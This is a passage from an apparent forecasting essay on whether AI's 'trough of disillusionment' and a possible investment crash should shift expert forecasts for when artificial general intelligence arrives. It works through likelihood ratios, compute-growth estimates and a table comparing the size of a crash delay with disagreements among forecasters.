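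The record of past hype cycles doesn't show whether entering the trough should raise or lower a forecast. The Economist estimates that about 50 technologies in 100 enter the trough, and that 20 of those go on to wide use. The number of successes among the other 50 is unknown. If it is 20, entering the trough has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no information about eventual use. The ratio rises to about 1.6 if only 10 succeed, which makes the trough a good sign, and falls to 0.44 if 40 do, which makes it a bad one. These figures concern wide use, so applying them to capability would need a further argument.

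Lowering the experts' 20% forecast because AI is in the trough would also risk counting the same evidence twice. The experts answered in April and May 2026, months after Gartner's announcement in January and after years of articles about disappointing AI projects, so their forecast presumably already takes the disappointment into account.

### Update two: a crash delays progress

For the second update, assume a 50% chance that AI investment crashes before artificial general intelligence arrives, and a delay of between zero and four years if it does. The average delay is then

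0.5 × 0 years + 0.5 × (0 to 4 years) = 0 to 2 years

A 50% probability is a reasonable assumption for a crash that cuts funding. The base rate for investment booms would justify a higher probability, but it counts falls in share prices, some of which would barely affect research. At a probability of 75%, the average delay is zero to three years.

Growth in computing power, one of the main reasons to expect a crash to hurt AI more than it hurt railways, provides a check on the upper limit of four years. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models normally grows fourfold each year, but only 1.5-fold in a slump, because new chips still get better for the same money. After a three-year slump, it would have grown 3.4-fold instead of 64-fold, and making up the difference would take a little over two years at the normal rate. A four-year delay would therefore need a slump of more than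 five and a half years, about as long as technology companies expect their chips to last.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Laboratories that lost their funding would also lose researchers, whose work produces much of the improvement that doesn't come from computing power. But investors might return quickly and spend heavily to catch up, as they did within a few years of earlier falls.

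The delay looks small beside the disagreement among existing forecasts:

| Source of difference | Size |
|---|---|
| Average delay from a possible crash | 0 to 2 years |
| Median date, experts against superforecasters | 3 years |
| Experts' median date if AGI comes before 2100, against the date with an even chance overall | About 7 years |
| The middle half of the experts' distribution, 2039 to 2065 | 26 years |

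Moving a median forecast from 2050 to 2051 or 2052 hardly changes what anyone should do. The same delay matters more to people who expect advanced AI soon. For someone whose median is the end of 2029, two years is most of the time remaining. But a crash can delay advanced AI only if it happens before advanced AI arrives. If the 50% chance of a crash is spread evenly over the six years to the end of 2032, only half of that chance falls before the end of 2029, and the average delay drops to between zero and one year.
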